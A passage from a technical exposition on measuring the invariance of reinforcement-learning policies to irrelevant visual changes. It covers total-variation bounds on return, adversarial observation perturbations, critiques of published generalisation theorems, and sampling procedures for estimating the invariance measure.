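An average also requires choosing which visits to count, because the agent may visit different states under f and under g. Andam and colleagues use the states that the policy visits when its observations are undisturbed. They show that this is enough to bound the loss of return, because the disturbed policy can reach unfamiliar states only by first acting differently in a familiar one. But the bound multiplies the average by a constant that can be very large, so a small average does not necessarily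 mean a small loss.

### Small adversarial perturbations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial MDP. In this model, an adversary replaces the observation of state s with any member of a permitted set B(s), while the environment continues from the true state. The corresponding worst-case divergence is

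max over s, max over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

In their experiments, B(s) contained every observation in which each number was within a budget ε of its original value. For Atari games, ε was 1/255, which is one brightness step per pixel. Changes this small were enough to reduce a standard DQN agent's score in Pong from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

This measure detects fragility to sensor noise and deliberate tampering but not to new backgrounds, because recolouring a wall from red to cyan changes each colour channel by up to its full range, far outside B(s). Conversely, a family of recolourings contains no pixel noise, so a policy with a low R over that family may still fail under such noise, as the DQN agent did in Pong. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) that their defence against small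 perturbations could extend to changes of colour, brightness and rotation.

The permitted set may also contain the true observation of a different state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a car with an inaccurate GPS position. If the true and reported positions require different steering, the car should not steer identically for both readings. In a toy problem with three states, their adversary replaces each state's observation with that of another state that needs a different action. The policy that was optimal without the adversary earns nothing, while a random policy is unaffected and still earns some reward. The colour swap in the previous section created the same conflict. A family of renderings that satisfies the block condition prevents this conflict, but a ball of perturbations around each observation may not.

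Measuring the worst case also requires finding the worst perturbation, and a weak search makes a policy look more robust than it is. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produce the strongest learned attacker against one agent are often ineffective against another. They therefore used 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work.

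### Continuous and deterministic actions

Robot policies often output continuous actions, such as joint torques. The usual choice is a Gaussian distribution, for which the network computes the mean. For continuous distributions, TV is half the integral of the absolute difference between the densities. If two one-dimensional Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart,

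TV = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1 and KL = d²/(2σ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a new background shifts the mean action by 0.1.

| Standard deviation | Distance between means | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9999994 | 50 |

The shift is the same in both rows, but R is far higher for the policy with less noise. R can therefore rise as a policy becomes less random during training, even if the network's mean output reacts no more strongly to the background. In the second row, TV is already so near its maximum that a larger shift would barely change it, whereas KL would still grow. Pinsker's inequality is useless there because it only bounds TV by 5, which is above its maximum.

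TV also depends on the number of action dimensions. If the mean shifts by 0.1 in each of 16 joints and σ is 0.1 in all of them, the distance between the means is 0.4, or four standard deviations. TV is then 0.95, compared with 0.38 for a single joint. R values from robots with different numbers of joints are therefore hard to compare.

TV between Gaussians with different covariances has no known closed form in general, but Devroye and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds within a constant factor of each other. KL has a closed form, which is one reason training methods often use it.

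For two Gaussians with equal σ and means a small distance d apart, TV is approximately d/(σ√(2π)), in line with a lemma in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). With d = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this gives 0.04. The leading term in a theorem by Zhang, Chen and colleagues is twice as large, giving 0.08. That fits a definition of TV without the factor of one half, so combining formulas from different papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

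A deterministic policy chooses one action with certainty, so the TV between its actions in two renderings is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. A change of a millionth in a torque therefore counts as much as a reversal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues handle this by imagining Gaussian noise added to each action, and derive a penalty proportional to the Euclidean distance between the two actions. The amount of noise is arbitrary, so it is simpler to report the distance itself, in the units of the action.

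*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) also compares action distributions, in this case those of optimal policies in different states. It uses TV for discrete actions and, for continuous actions, the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the mean actions. The second distance is easy to interpret but is unaffected by changes in the policy's randomness. If a new rendering doubles the standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged, this distance is 0, while TV is 0.32.

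Discrete policies can also be deterministic. A DQN agent normally picks the action with the highest estimated value, so R is 1 if any rendering changes the best action in even one state. More informative measures are the share of visited states in which the action changes, or the margin between the best and second-best values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a related measure, the share of an agent's actions that provably cannot change under any permitted perturbation.

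Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, note that agents usually sample their actions in training but act deterministically once trained. The same network can have very different values of R in the two modes. If a new rendering lowers the probability of left from 0.55 to 0.45, TV is 0.1 for the sampling policy and 1 for the deterministic policy, which always takes the more likely of the two actions. If it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, TV is 0.4 for the sampling policy and 0 for the deterministic one. R should be computed in the mode in which the agent will run.

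### A useless policy with R = 0 and a harmless one with R = 1

A policy that always goes right has R = 0, but in the coin game it collects the coin only when the coin is on the right. A policy that picks every action with equal probability also has R = 0. Invariance alone therefore doesn't show that a policy is competent, and R is informative only alongside the return.

Partial randomness has a similar effect. If an agent replaces a fraction λ of its actions with random ones, every TV between its induced policies is multiplied by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, an R of 0.4 becomes 0.2, although the network relies on the background exactly as before. A fair comparison between two agents has to use the same λ for both.

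Han and colleagues ran into this problem during training. Their encoder, the part of the network that converts an image into a shorter list of numbers, could minimize their penalty on differences between environments by mapping every image to the same list, so they added a second term that pushes the lists for different observations apart.

Conversely, a policy can react strongly to an irrelevant feature without losing any return. Suppose a robot has to cross an empty grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, and going up first takes as many steps as going right first. A policy that goes up first on a red background and right first on a cyan one has a TV of 1 in the starting state, so R = 1, but it reaches the goal equally fast on both. Oikarinen and colleagues write that taking a different but equally good action under perturbation "is not a problem".

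### Weighting by the cost of the changed action

Action values can separate harmless changes in a policy's actions from harmful ones. For example, suppose that in some state, going up or left has an action value of 10, while going right leads into a pit and has a value of 0. In rendering f, the policy always goes up. The table shows three possible reactions to a new rendering. The last column is the expected action value lost if the new rendering affects only this decision.

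| Policy in the new rendering | TV | TV × state importance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Up 90%, right 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 10 | 10 |

TV is higher for the harmless switch to the left than for the reaction that leads to the pit one time in ten, and it is the same for the harmless switch as for certain disaster. Liang and colleagues multiply the divergence in each state by that state's importance, defined as the difference between its highest and lowest action values. In Pong, the importance is high when the agent's paddle is close to the ball. This weighting emphasizes critical states, but it is the same whichever actions the policy switches between. As the third column shows, a switch between two good actions still gets a large penalty if some third action is disastrous.

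Oikarinen and colleagues attach the weight to individual actions. For a DQN agent, they compute lower and upper limits on each action value over all permitted perturbations. Let a be the action taken and y an alternative. The penalty for y is

Q_diff × max(0, upper limit for y − lower limit for a + ½Q_diff),

where Q_diff is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or 0 if it does not. The second factor measures how far the two ranges overlap, with a safety margin of ½Q_diff. Suppose Q(s, a) is 5, with a lower limit of 4. An alternative worth 4.8 with an upper limit of 5.8 could overtake a, but its penalty is only 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38. An alternative worth 1 with an upper limit of 3 cannot overtake a, yet its penalty is 4 × 1 = 4 because it falls within the margin. The method tolerates confusion between similar actions and demands a wide gap between a good action and a bad one.

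Andam and colleagues derive a bound that contains the expected loss directly. Its first term is the average negative advantage, −A(s, a), with states drawn from the undisturbed policy and actions from the disturbed one. A switch between equally good actions contributes nothing to this term. The bound still needs a second term proportional to the average TV, because the advantage is calculated as if the agent returned to its original behaviour from the next step on.

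This assumption can fail. In the example above, going left is as good as going up if the policy then continues as it does in f. But suppose the left-hand route passes a second pit, and the new rendering causes the agent to step into it. The table's calculation would still give the switch to the left an expected loss of 0. To show that the switch is harmless, one must also check the later states that the agent reaches in the new rendering.

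Small divergences also add up. If TV is 0.05 at every step, the probability that the actions in two renderings differ at least once in 20 steps can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Whether a different action matters depends on the route. Liang and colleagues give the example of two policies that both reach home safely when undisturbed. A very small change of action can be fatal on the route that passes close to a bomb, but the same change is harmless on the route that stays farther away.

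Their method, WocaR-RL, therefore combines the importance weights with an estimate of the worst return that perturbations could cause over a whole episode. In the Atari game BankHeist, with ε = 3/255, it scored 754 under the strongest attack they used, compared with 508 for the defence by Oikarinen and colleagues and 489 for the one by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Without an attack, all three scored about 1,200. WocaR-RL's advantage under attack cannot be attributed to the importance weights alone, but removing them did reduce robustness in a simulated running task.

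In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam and colleagues estimate the disturbed return from episodes the agent has already recorded, without training an additional network. For each action in an episode, they divide its approximate probability under the worst perturbation by its probability when the episode was recorded. They then multiply these ratios together and weight the episode's return by the product. This captures effects that build up over many steps, but the estimates can become very noisy because a product of many ratios may shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

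All the cost-weighted measures depend on estimates of action values or returns, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar rendering. R requires only the policy's action probabilities for different renderings of the same state.

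## Working out what invariance guarantees in a new rendering

If a policy has R = 0.01, a new rendering changes the probability of any action by at most one percentage point in any state. Return can still fall by far more than one per cent, because a single changed action may lead the agent into states it would otherwise have avoided. A guarantee about return therefore has to account for the effects of a changed action over the rest of the episode.

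Let J_f and J_g be a policy's expected returns under renderings f and g. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The two renderings share starting states, rewards and dynamics, and R covers a family that contains both.

### How far the two renderings can drift apart

In 2019, Slaoui and colleagues proved a bound on |J_f − J_g| in terms of their Lipschitz constant K multiplied by the largest distance between the two renderings of a state. Their proof uses this product only as an upper limit on TV, so R can replace it. The proof is as follows.

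1. Let p_t and q_t be the joint distributions of state and action at step t under f and g. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at that step differ by at most TV(p_t, q_t).
2. At step 0, the states have the same distribution under both renderings. Only the choice of action differs, so TV(p_0, q_0) ≤ R.
3. The dynamics turn a state and an action into a next state in the same way under both renderings. Passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the TV between them, so the distributions of states at step 1 are at most R apart.
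4. The choice of action at step 1 adds at most another R, so TV(p_1, q_1) ≤ 2R. Repeating the argument gives TV(p_t, q_t) ≤ (t + 1)R, and TV never exceeds 1.

Discounting the differences in reward and adding them up gives

|J_f − J_g| ≤ Σ γ^t min(1, (t + 1)R) ≤ R/(1 − γ)².

The last expression drops the cap of 1 and uses the fact that the sum of (t + 1)γ^t is 1/(1 − γ)².

The bound is proportional to the width of the reward range. The published version has an extra factor of 2r_max because it allows rewards from −r_max to r_max. The position of the range does not matter, because adding a constant to every reward shifts both returns equally.

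Slaoui and colleagues compared their bound with measured returns in a 3 × 3 grid, where an agent moves up or right towards a goal and must avoid a fire. The agent sees its position and an irrelevant number, which is +5 in one rendering and −5 in the other. They trained the agent on one rendering and penalised differences between the network's internal features in the two renderings. Stronger penalties reduced both the bound and the measured difference in return.

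The grid has two optimal paths. An agent trained on both renderings without the penalty solved the task easily, yet took the same path in both with a probability of only 86%. Switching paths makes R large, so the bound permits a large loss, but the switch is harmless here, as it was in the empty grid of the previous section.

### A tighter bound from running both renderings side by side

The drift argument adds R at every step, even for runs that have already diverged. A coupling avoids this double counting. It draws two random choices together so that each keeps its own distribution but they coincide as often as possible.

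We can compare two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one seeing rendering f and the other seeing g. While the copies are in the same state, we can draw their actions jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − R. If the actions agree, both copies move to the same next state. After the first disagreement, the copies run separately.

The probability that every action up to and including step t agrees is at least (1 − R)^(t+1). In that case, both copies earn the same reward at step t. Otherwise, their rewards differ by at most 1. Therefore

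|J_f − J_g| ≤ Σ γ^t [1 − (1 − R)^(t+1)]

= 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − R)/(1 − γ(1 − R))

= R/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γR)).

With R = 0.1, by the drift argument, the two distributions could have nothing in common after ten decisions. But the coupling shows that at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the paired runs are still identical.

The coupling bound is the smallest possible bound that depends only on R, γ and the range of rewards, because some problems reach it exactly. In one such problem, the agent starts alive. The right action earns 1 and keeps it alive, while the wrong action earns 0 and puts it in a state where it never earns anything again. Under f, the policy always takes the right action, so its return is 1/(1 − γ). Under g, it takes the wrong action with probability R, so its expected reward at step t is (1 − R)^(t+1), the probability that it has made no mistake through step t. The difference between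 the two expected returns equals the coupling bound.

The same proof applies when the background changes during the episode, as long as the policy acts only on the current picture and the agent's actions do not affect the background. While the two copies share a state, they see two members of the family at each step, and their actions agree with probability at least 1 − R. So R also limits the difference in return between two background videos.

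The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when the agent uses an imperfect model of its environment. It is relevant here because a change of rendering alters which states follow one another, much as a model error does. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh and notes that the effect of a model error grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the lemma's bound to one that is tight, including its constants, and grows sublinearly with the transition error, as the coupling bound does with R.

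### What the bounds allow at a discount of 0.99

With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100.

| R | Uncapped drift bound, R/(1 − γ)² | Capped drift bound | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63.4 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

At R = 0.001, the three bounds nearly agree, because the policy is unlikely to make a mistake within the roughly 100 steps that matter at this discount. At R = 0.01, the uncapped bound allows for losing the entire return, while the coupling bound guarantees at least about half of a perfect return. At R = 0.1, all three bounds guarantee almost none of it.

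To guarantee a loss of at most a fraction x of the maximum return, R must not exceed x(1 − γ)/(1 − γx). At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.0099 for a loss of one half, 0.0011 for a tenth and 0.0001 for a hundredth. The limit gets stricter as γ approaches 1. Xie and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.999, where even an R of 0.001 allows a loss of half the maximum return.

The same formula gives the smallest R that could explain an observed drop in return. If a policy's return falls from 90 to 40 at γ = 0.99, R must be at least 0.0099. A change of about one per cent in the policy's actions could therefore be enough to cause this drop if each mistake is fatal, so a large drop in return does not show that the policy reacts strongly to the rendering in every state.

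These bounds limit how much the return can change between renderings, not how high it is. For example, a policy that earns 90 in one rendering and has R = 0.001 earns at least 80.9 in any other rendering of the family. The guarantee also requires R to cover the new rendering, not just the training ones.

### When mistakes are cheap

In many tasks, the agent can recover from a wrong action, and the coupling bound is then far too pessimistic. A better bound for these tasks follows from the performance difference lemma, which Xie and colleagues take from work by Kakade and Langford in 2002:

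J_g − J_f = (1/(1 − γ)) × average of A_f(s, a).

Here A_f is the advantage under the policy μ_f. The average is over the states the agent visits under g, weighted toward earlier visits, and the actions μ_g takes in them.

The average advantage of μ_f's own actions is zero in every state. Replacing them with μ_g's actions changes this average by at most TV times the difference between the best and worst action values. If this difference is at most q in every state, then

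|J_f − J_g| ≤ Rq/(1 − γ).

Suppose that no wrong action reduces value by more than q = 2. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01, the return can then change by at most 2, whereas the coupling bound allows a change of 50. In the problem where one mistake ends all reward, q is 100 and the formula gives 100, so the coupling bound is tighter.

The average TV over the states visited under g can replace R in this formula. But q describes action values under the policy μ_f, and a user who knows those values only for visited states might miss a serious mistake in other states.

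### From two renderings to the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap compares the training renderings with the whole family, so its size depends on how much of the family the training covered. Xie and colleagues call this share Z, the total probability of the training renderings under the distribution from which all renderings are drawn. If training uses three of four equally likely backgrounds, Z is 0.75.

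Let η be the average return over the training renderings, η′ the average over the unseen ones, and ζ the average over the whole family. Then ζ = Zη + (1 − Z)η′, so

η − ζ = (1 − Z)(η − η′).

The difference between η and η′ is an average of differences between pairs of renderings, each pair consisting of one training rendering and one unseen rendering. None of these can exceed the bound for a pair. The gap is therefore at most

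(1 − Z) × R/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γR)).

The coin game with coloured backgrounds gives a quick check. Each episode is a single decision, so γ can be set to 0 and the pairwise bound is R. The training pairing of colours and coin positions has a probability of one half, so Z = 0.5. The gap was half the TV for both policies. The policy that responded to both coin and colour had a TV of 0.35 and a gap of 0.175, and the colour-only policy had a TV of 0.90 and a gap of 0.45.

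Z is often much smaller than the number of training renderings suggests. If background colours come from a continuous range, each exact shade has probability zero, so 500 training colours together also have probability zero. Z is then 0, and the factor 1 − Z is 1 however many colours the agent has seen. More training colours may still help, but only by lowering R or raising the training return.

### The theorems of Xie and colleagues

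Xie and colleagues reach their result by a longer route, through a comparison of two policies. One is the policy π before a training update, and the other is the policy π̃ after it. They start from a surrogate objective, an estimate of the new policy's training return that uses data from the old one:

L = η(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) × average advantage of π̃'s actions in the states that π visits.

The surrogate ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states. Theorem 3.3 limits the resulting error. Let D_train be the average TV between the old and new policies, taken over the training renderings and the states that the old policy visits. Then

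η(π̃) ≥ L − 2γε D_train/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states and training renderings, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

Theorem 3.4 extends this inequality to the return over all renderings, ζ(π̃). It subtracts three more terms, each multiplied by 1 − Z:

- a constant, C = 2r_max(1 − Z)/(1 − γ);
- a term proportional to D_1, the average TV between the old and new policies in the training renderings, now over states that the new policy visits;
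- a term proportional to D_2, the same average in the unseen renderings.

When Z = 1, all three vanish and the bound for ζ is the same as the bound for η.

An agent in training can estimate D_train but not D_2, so the remaining theorems relate D_2 to known quantities. Theorem 3.5 replaces the states that the new policy visits with those that the old policy visits, which introduces a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ). This replaces D_1 with a multiple of D_train, and D_2 with a multiple of D_eval, which is the TV between the policies in unseen renderings, averaged over the states that the old policy visits.

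R enters in Theorem 3.7. To compare the new and old policies in an unseen rendering, the proof takes a detour through a training rendering. It goes from the new policy in the unseen rendering to the new policy in the training rendering, then to the old policy in the training rendering, and finally to the old policy in the unseen rendering. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance is at most the sum of these three. The change of rendering costs at most R_π̃ for the new policy and R_π for the old one, while the middle distance is the change made by the update. After a correction for the different states visited in each rendering, the result is

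D_eval ≤ (1 + 2γσ/(1 − γ))R_π + R_π̃ + D_train,

where σ is the largest TV between the old and new policies in any state and training rendering.

Corollary 3.8 combines all of this into one line:

ζ(π̃) ≥ L − C_train D_train − C_π R_π − C_π̃ R_π̃ − C.

The three coefficients depend on γ, Z, and the sizes of the advantages and the update. Xie and colleagues read the corollary as a proof that lowering R_π and R_π̃ improves generalisation.

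### Where the corollary loses the effect of invariance

A fully invariant policy has R = 0 and earns the same return in every rendering, so its generalisation gap is zero. The corollary still includes the constant C, because C does not depend on R. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is 20 when Z = 0.9 and 100 when Z = 0.5. The maximum return is also 100, so at Z = 0.5 the corollary gives no information, even about a fully invariant policy.

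C comes from an early step in the proof. The difference between ζ(π̃) and L includes the old policy's generalisation gap, ζ(π) − η(π). Xie and colleagues bound this gap by assuming the worst possible rewards in the renderings that differ. They don't use R, even though invariance should control this gap.

The corollary's other terms do contain R, but only to bound D_2 from above. Suppose the old and new policies are identical. Then L is the training return η(π), and D_train, D_1, D_2 and D_eval are all zero, since a policy doesn't differ from itself in any rendering. Theorem 3.4 reduces to ζ(π) ≥ η(π) − C. The corollary still subtracts two terms in R, even though the D_2 they bound is already zero. Lowering R tightens the corollary, but can't make it better than Theorem 3.4, which doesn't contain R.

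The table shows the largest generalisation gap each result allows for identical policies. The bounds are calculated with γ = 0.99, Z = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a largest absolute advantage of 10 in the unseen renderings.

| R | Theorem 3.4 | Corollary 3.8 | (1 − Z) × coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 20.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 24 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 60 | 9.2 |

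The direct bound in the last column never exceeds C, because even at R = 1 it is only (1 − Z)/(1 − γ) times the width of the reward range, which is at most 2r_max.

None of this makes the corollary false, and Xie and colleagues did not aim for the tightest bound. It also addresses a question that the direct bound leaves open, namely whether an improvement calculated from training data carries over to unseen renderings. There is a shorter answer to that question too. Theorem 3.3 gives a lower limit on the new policy's training return, and the direct bound limits how much of that return is lost across the family:

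ζ(π̃) ≥ L − 2γε D_train/(1 − γ)² − (1 − Z) × R_π̃/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γR_π̃)).

The only robustness term in this version is the new policy's, R_π̃. When R_π̃ = 0, the last term vanishes, so the guarantee for all renderings is as good as the guarantee for training.

Xie and colleagues' claim to the first rigorous proof that robustness to irrelevant features improves generalisation is too broad. The 2019 proposition by Slaoui and colleagues already shows that a policy whose actions vary less between renderings has a smaller worst-case difference in return. It covers one pair of renderings at a time, but the short calculation with Z above extends it to an average over a family. Xie and colleagues cite that work as an example of domain randomisation, the practice of varying the renderings during training, but do not discuss its proposition. Their new contribution is the analysis of a policy update.

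### A squared bound that fails

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that looks much stronger. Let α be the largest TV between the policy's action distributions in the training and test renderings, and let ε now be the largest absolute advantage. Their Theorem 1 states that

J_train − J_test ≤ 2εγα²/(1 − γ)².

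The theorem is not true in general, as a problem with a single state shows. If it were, cutting the divergence α by a factor of ten would cut the possible loss by a factor of a hundred, because the theorem squares α.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0. The policy picks the rewarded action with probability 0.6 in the training rendering and 0.5 in the test rendering, so α is 0.1 and both advantages in the test rendering have an absolute value of 0.5. With γ = 0.1, the expected returns are 0.6/0.9 and 0.5/0.9, a difference of 0.111, but the formula's bound is only 0.0012. At γ = 0 the bound is zero, though the policy still earns 0.1 less on average in the test rendering.

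In this example the reward depends on the action, whereas Sun and colleagues define rewards that depend only on the state. The theorem also fails under their definition, even at an ordinary discount factor. Suppose the agent that loses everything after one wrong action instead receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins alive, whatever action it then takes. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never errs has a return of 100. A policy that errs with probability 0.001 at each step has a return of 91.0, a loss of 9.0. The largest absolute advantage is 90.0, so the formula gives a maximum loss of only 1.8.

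The mistake is in how the proof uses a coupling. It separates runs in which the two policies have agreed at every step before t from runs in which they have not, and treats the first group as contributing no difference. In those runs the agent is in the same state at step t under both renderings, but its action there may still differ. The proof therefore omits the loss that arises when the policies first disagree.

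The formula comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a training algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. The TRPO result bounds the error of the surrogate objective L, and there the square is correct. L already includes the value of the new policy's different actions and omits only the effect of reaching different states. That omission matters only if the policies disagreed earlier, which has a probability of roughly tα when α is small. The new actions must also have a non-zero average advantage in those states, and this average is at most 2αε. The error is therefore proportional to α².

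A bound on the surrogate's error does not bound the difference between the two policies' returns, as the single-state example shows. Starting from the test policy, the surrogate predicts a return of 0.5/0.9 + 0.1/0.9 for the training policy. This is exactly right, because with only one state the policies cannot reach different states. The returns still differ by 0.111.

Sun and colleagues then argue that, because TV² is at most the KL divergence, the loss of return is at most proportional to KL. They cite this to support the KL penalty in their algorithm, SCPL. A smaller KL divergence does give a better guarantee, but the bound on the loss is not proportional to KL. By Pinsker's inequality, R is at most the square root of half the largest KL divergence, and we can substitute this value into the coupling bound. At γ = 0.99, a largest KL of 0.0002 gives R ≤ 0.01 and a possible loss of 50. Reducing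 KL a hundredfold gives R ≤ 0.001 and a possible loss of 9, so the guarantee improves by a factor of five or six.

### Bounds based on the distance between representations

For a deterministic policy, R is 1 if any action changes even slightly, so the bounds that use R don't help with a robot whose network outputs exact joint movements. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case by considering an encoder that turns each image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a deterministic policy that computes the action from it. Let δ be the largest distance, over all training images, between the representation of an image and that of the same image with a distractor added.

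Their theorem treats the training image as the state and assumes that small changes have limited effects throughout the system, with the limits given by the following Lipschitz constants.

| Constant | Limits the change in | Per unit of change in |
|---|---|---|
| L_1 | next state | state |
| L_2 | next state | action |
| L_3 | reward | state |
| L_4 | reward | action |
| L_5 | action | representation |
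| L_6 | representation | image |

The theorem also assumes that one can draw all the randomness of an episode in advance, so that two runs can share it. When the test environment has the same dynamics and starting states as the training environment, it states that an episode of N steps satisfies

|J_test − J_train| ≤ L_4 L_5 δ(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ).

The distractor moves the representation by at most δ, so the action changes by at most L_5 δ and the reward at each step by at most L_4 L_5 δ. The full theorem has two further terms for small differences in dynamics and starting states. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the representation distance is the most important factor, because an algorithm's designer can reduce it but cannot alter the physics of the test environment.

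The smoothness assumptions exclude many tasks. A robot that stops just short of a ledge and one that goes a millimetre too far end up in very different states, so L_2 is infinite or extremely large. Rewards for touching an object have the same problem, because they jump from 0 to 1 on contact. The bounds based on TV don't require smoothness and hold for any dynamics and any bounded reward function.

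The proof also has a gap because it compares the rewards of the original and changed actions in the same sequence of states, as if the distractor had no effect on where the agent goes. Suppose a robot moves along a line from position 0. Its action is the distance it moves, and its reward is 1 at position 0 and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 1. In the training rendering, the robot stands still and earns 1 at every step. A distractor makes it move 0.1 to the right at each step, so its reward drops to 0 after ten steps. The reward depends only on position, so L_4 is 0 and the theorem predicts no loss.

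One can repair the argument by treating the changed action as a change in the dynamics. At each step, the distractor shifts the next state by up to L_2 L_5 δ. Earlier shifts also carry forward, and each step multiplies them by at most ν = L_1 + L_2 L_5 L_6. After t steps, the two runs can be as far apart as

L_2 L_5 δ(1 + ν + ν² + … + ν^(t−1)).

Each unit of this distance can change the reward by L_3 + L_4 L_5 L_6, and the corrected bound adds the discounted sum of these changes to the original expression. In the robot-on-a-line example, the action does not depend on the position in the training rendering, so ν is 1 and the formula gives the exact distance, 0.1t. But if ν is 1.1, the sum in brackets reaches about 138,000 after 100 steps, and the bound is useless unless δ is tiny.

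Under the corrected formula, identical representations still guarantee identical returns, which supports the advice to reduce δ. But a small δ guarantees much less than the published formula suggests, because the loss depends on whether the task corrects small errors or amplifies them.

An encoder can keep δ small while reacting strongly to other changes in the image. Lyu and colleagues remark that L_6 has to be at most δ divided by the largest distance between an image and its distracted version, but this condition is sufficient, not necessary. An encoder may respond sharply to the position of a small object and ignore the background, in which case L_6 is large while δ is zero for background changes. The policy does not need identical representations either, since it can ignore the parts that the distractor affects.

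A last theorem by Lyu and colleagues accounts for the agent estimating its training return from a limited number of episodes, n. It adds one term proportional to 1/√n and another for the flexibility of the set of possible policies. For a policy with m adjustable weights of limited size, the second term is of the order of √(m/n). Both terms go to zero as n grows, but the term in δ does not depend on n, so more experience in the same rendering reduces that term only if it also changes the representation.

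## Measuring invariance in a trained policy

Calculating the bounds on return requires the policy's value of R, or at least an upper limit on it. In a small grid world with a few background colours, a program can find R by checking every state under every pair of renderings. A video game or a robot that uses a camera has far too many states for that, so a tester has to estimate R from a sample.

### Collecting the comparisons

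1. Fix the family of renderings and a rule for drawing from it, such as 200 background images with equal probability. Include renderings that the agent did not train on.
2. Run the policy and save the simulator's internal state at randomly chosen steps. Save further states from runs in new renderings and from runs with random actions or unusual starting positions, and keep these groups apart in the results.
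3. Draw each saved state in several renderings. If the network receives a stack of recent frames or has a memory, redraw the whole history in each rendering.
4. Give every picture to the network in the mode in which the agent will run. Record the action probabilities and compute TV for each pair of renderings of the same state.
5. Report the maximum, the mean and several quantiles of these values, together with the return in each rendering and the policy's average entropy.

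Saving the simulator's internal state matters because two separate runs, one in each rendering, may reach different states once their actions differ. Comparing them step by step would then mix reactions to the rendering with reactions to the state. With a real robot, there is no simulator state to save, but a tester can keep the scene still and change the cloth behind it, or edit recorded images, though a careless edit may cover the object that the robot needs.

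Rendering the images and running the network take most of the computing time, and comparing the outputs takes almost none. Running the network once on each of 100 renderings of a state gives 4,950 pairs of outputs to compare.

The quantiles show how the reactions are distributed across pairs. Suppose one policy has a TV of 0.05 in every pair, while another has a TV of 1 in 5% of pairs and 0 in the rest. Both have a mean of 0.05, but the 99th percentile is 0.05 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

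Entropy measures how random a policy is. For action probabilities p(a), it is the sum of −p(a) ln p(a), which is 0 when one action has probability 1 and ln k when all k actions are equally likely. A low divergence is less informative when the entropy is near its maximum, as the coin game below illustrates.

### What the largest sampled value says about R

R is the supremum of the TV over a set that includes every sampled pair, so it is at least as large as the largest TV in the sample. It may be much larger. Suppose one pair in 1,000 has a TV of 0.9 and all the others have a TV of 0.05. A sample of 100 pairs has a 90% chance of missing the rare pairs, in which case its maximum is 0.05. A sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains at least one rare pair. The maxima of two policies are therefore comparable only if both were measured on the same number of pairs.

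A lower bound on R can refute a claim that a policy is invariant, but a guarantee about return needs an upper bound on R. A random sample can instead put an upper bound on the share of pairs with a high TV.

Let q be the share of all pairs whose TV exceeds some threshold, such as 0.1. The probability that n independent pairs all stay at or below the threshold is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

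q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independent pairs exceeds the threshold, then at most about 3/n of all pairs do, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 pairs, the limit is about 0.03%. The same limit holds when the threshold is the largest TV in the sample. If one pair exceeds a threshold that was fixed beforehand, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

Even a 0.03% share of strong reactions may be too high. If each pair compares a random step of an episode in a familiar rendering and a random new one, and episodes last 1,000 steps, that share means an average of 0.3 strong reactions per episode. Up to 30% of episodes could therefore contain at least one. To lower that limit to 1%, the tester would need about 300,000 independent pairs without a strong reaction.

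A search can find bad pairs faster than random sampling can. For example, a program can vary the background hue in small steps, keep the hue with the highest TV, and then vary its brightness. This usually gives a tighter lower bound on R, but the rule of three no longer applies because the pairs were not drawn at random. An upper bound requires a calculation that covers every member of the family, like the limits on action values that Oikarinen and colleagues compute for small perturbations.

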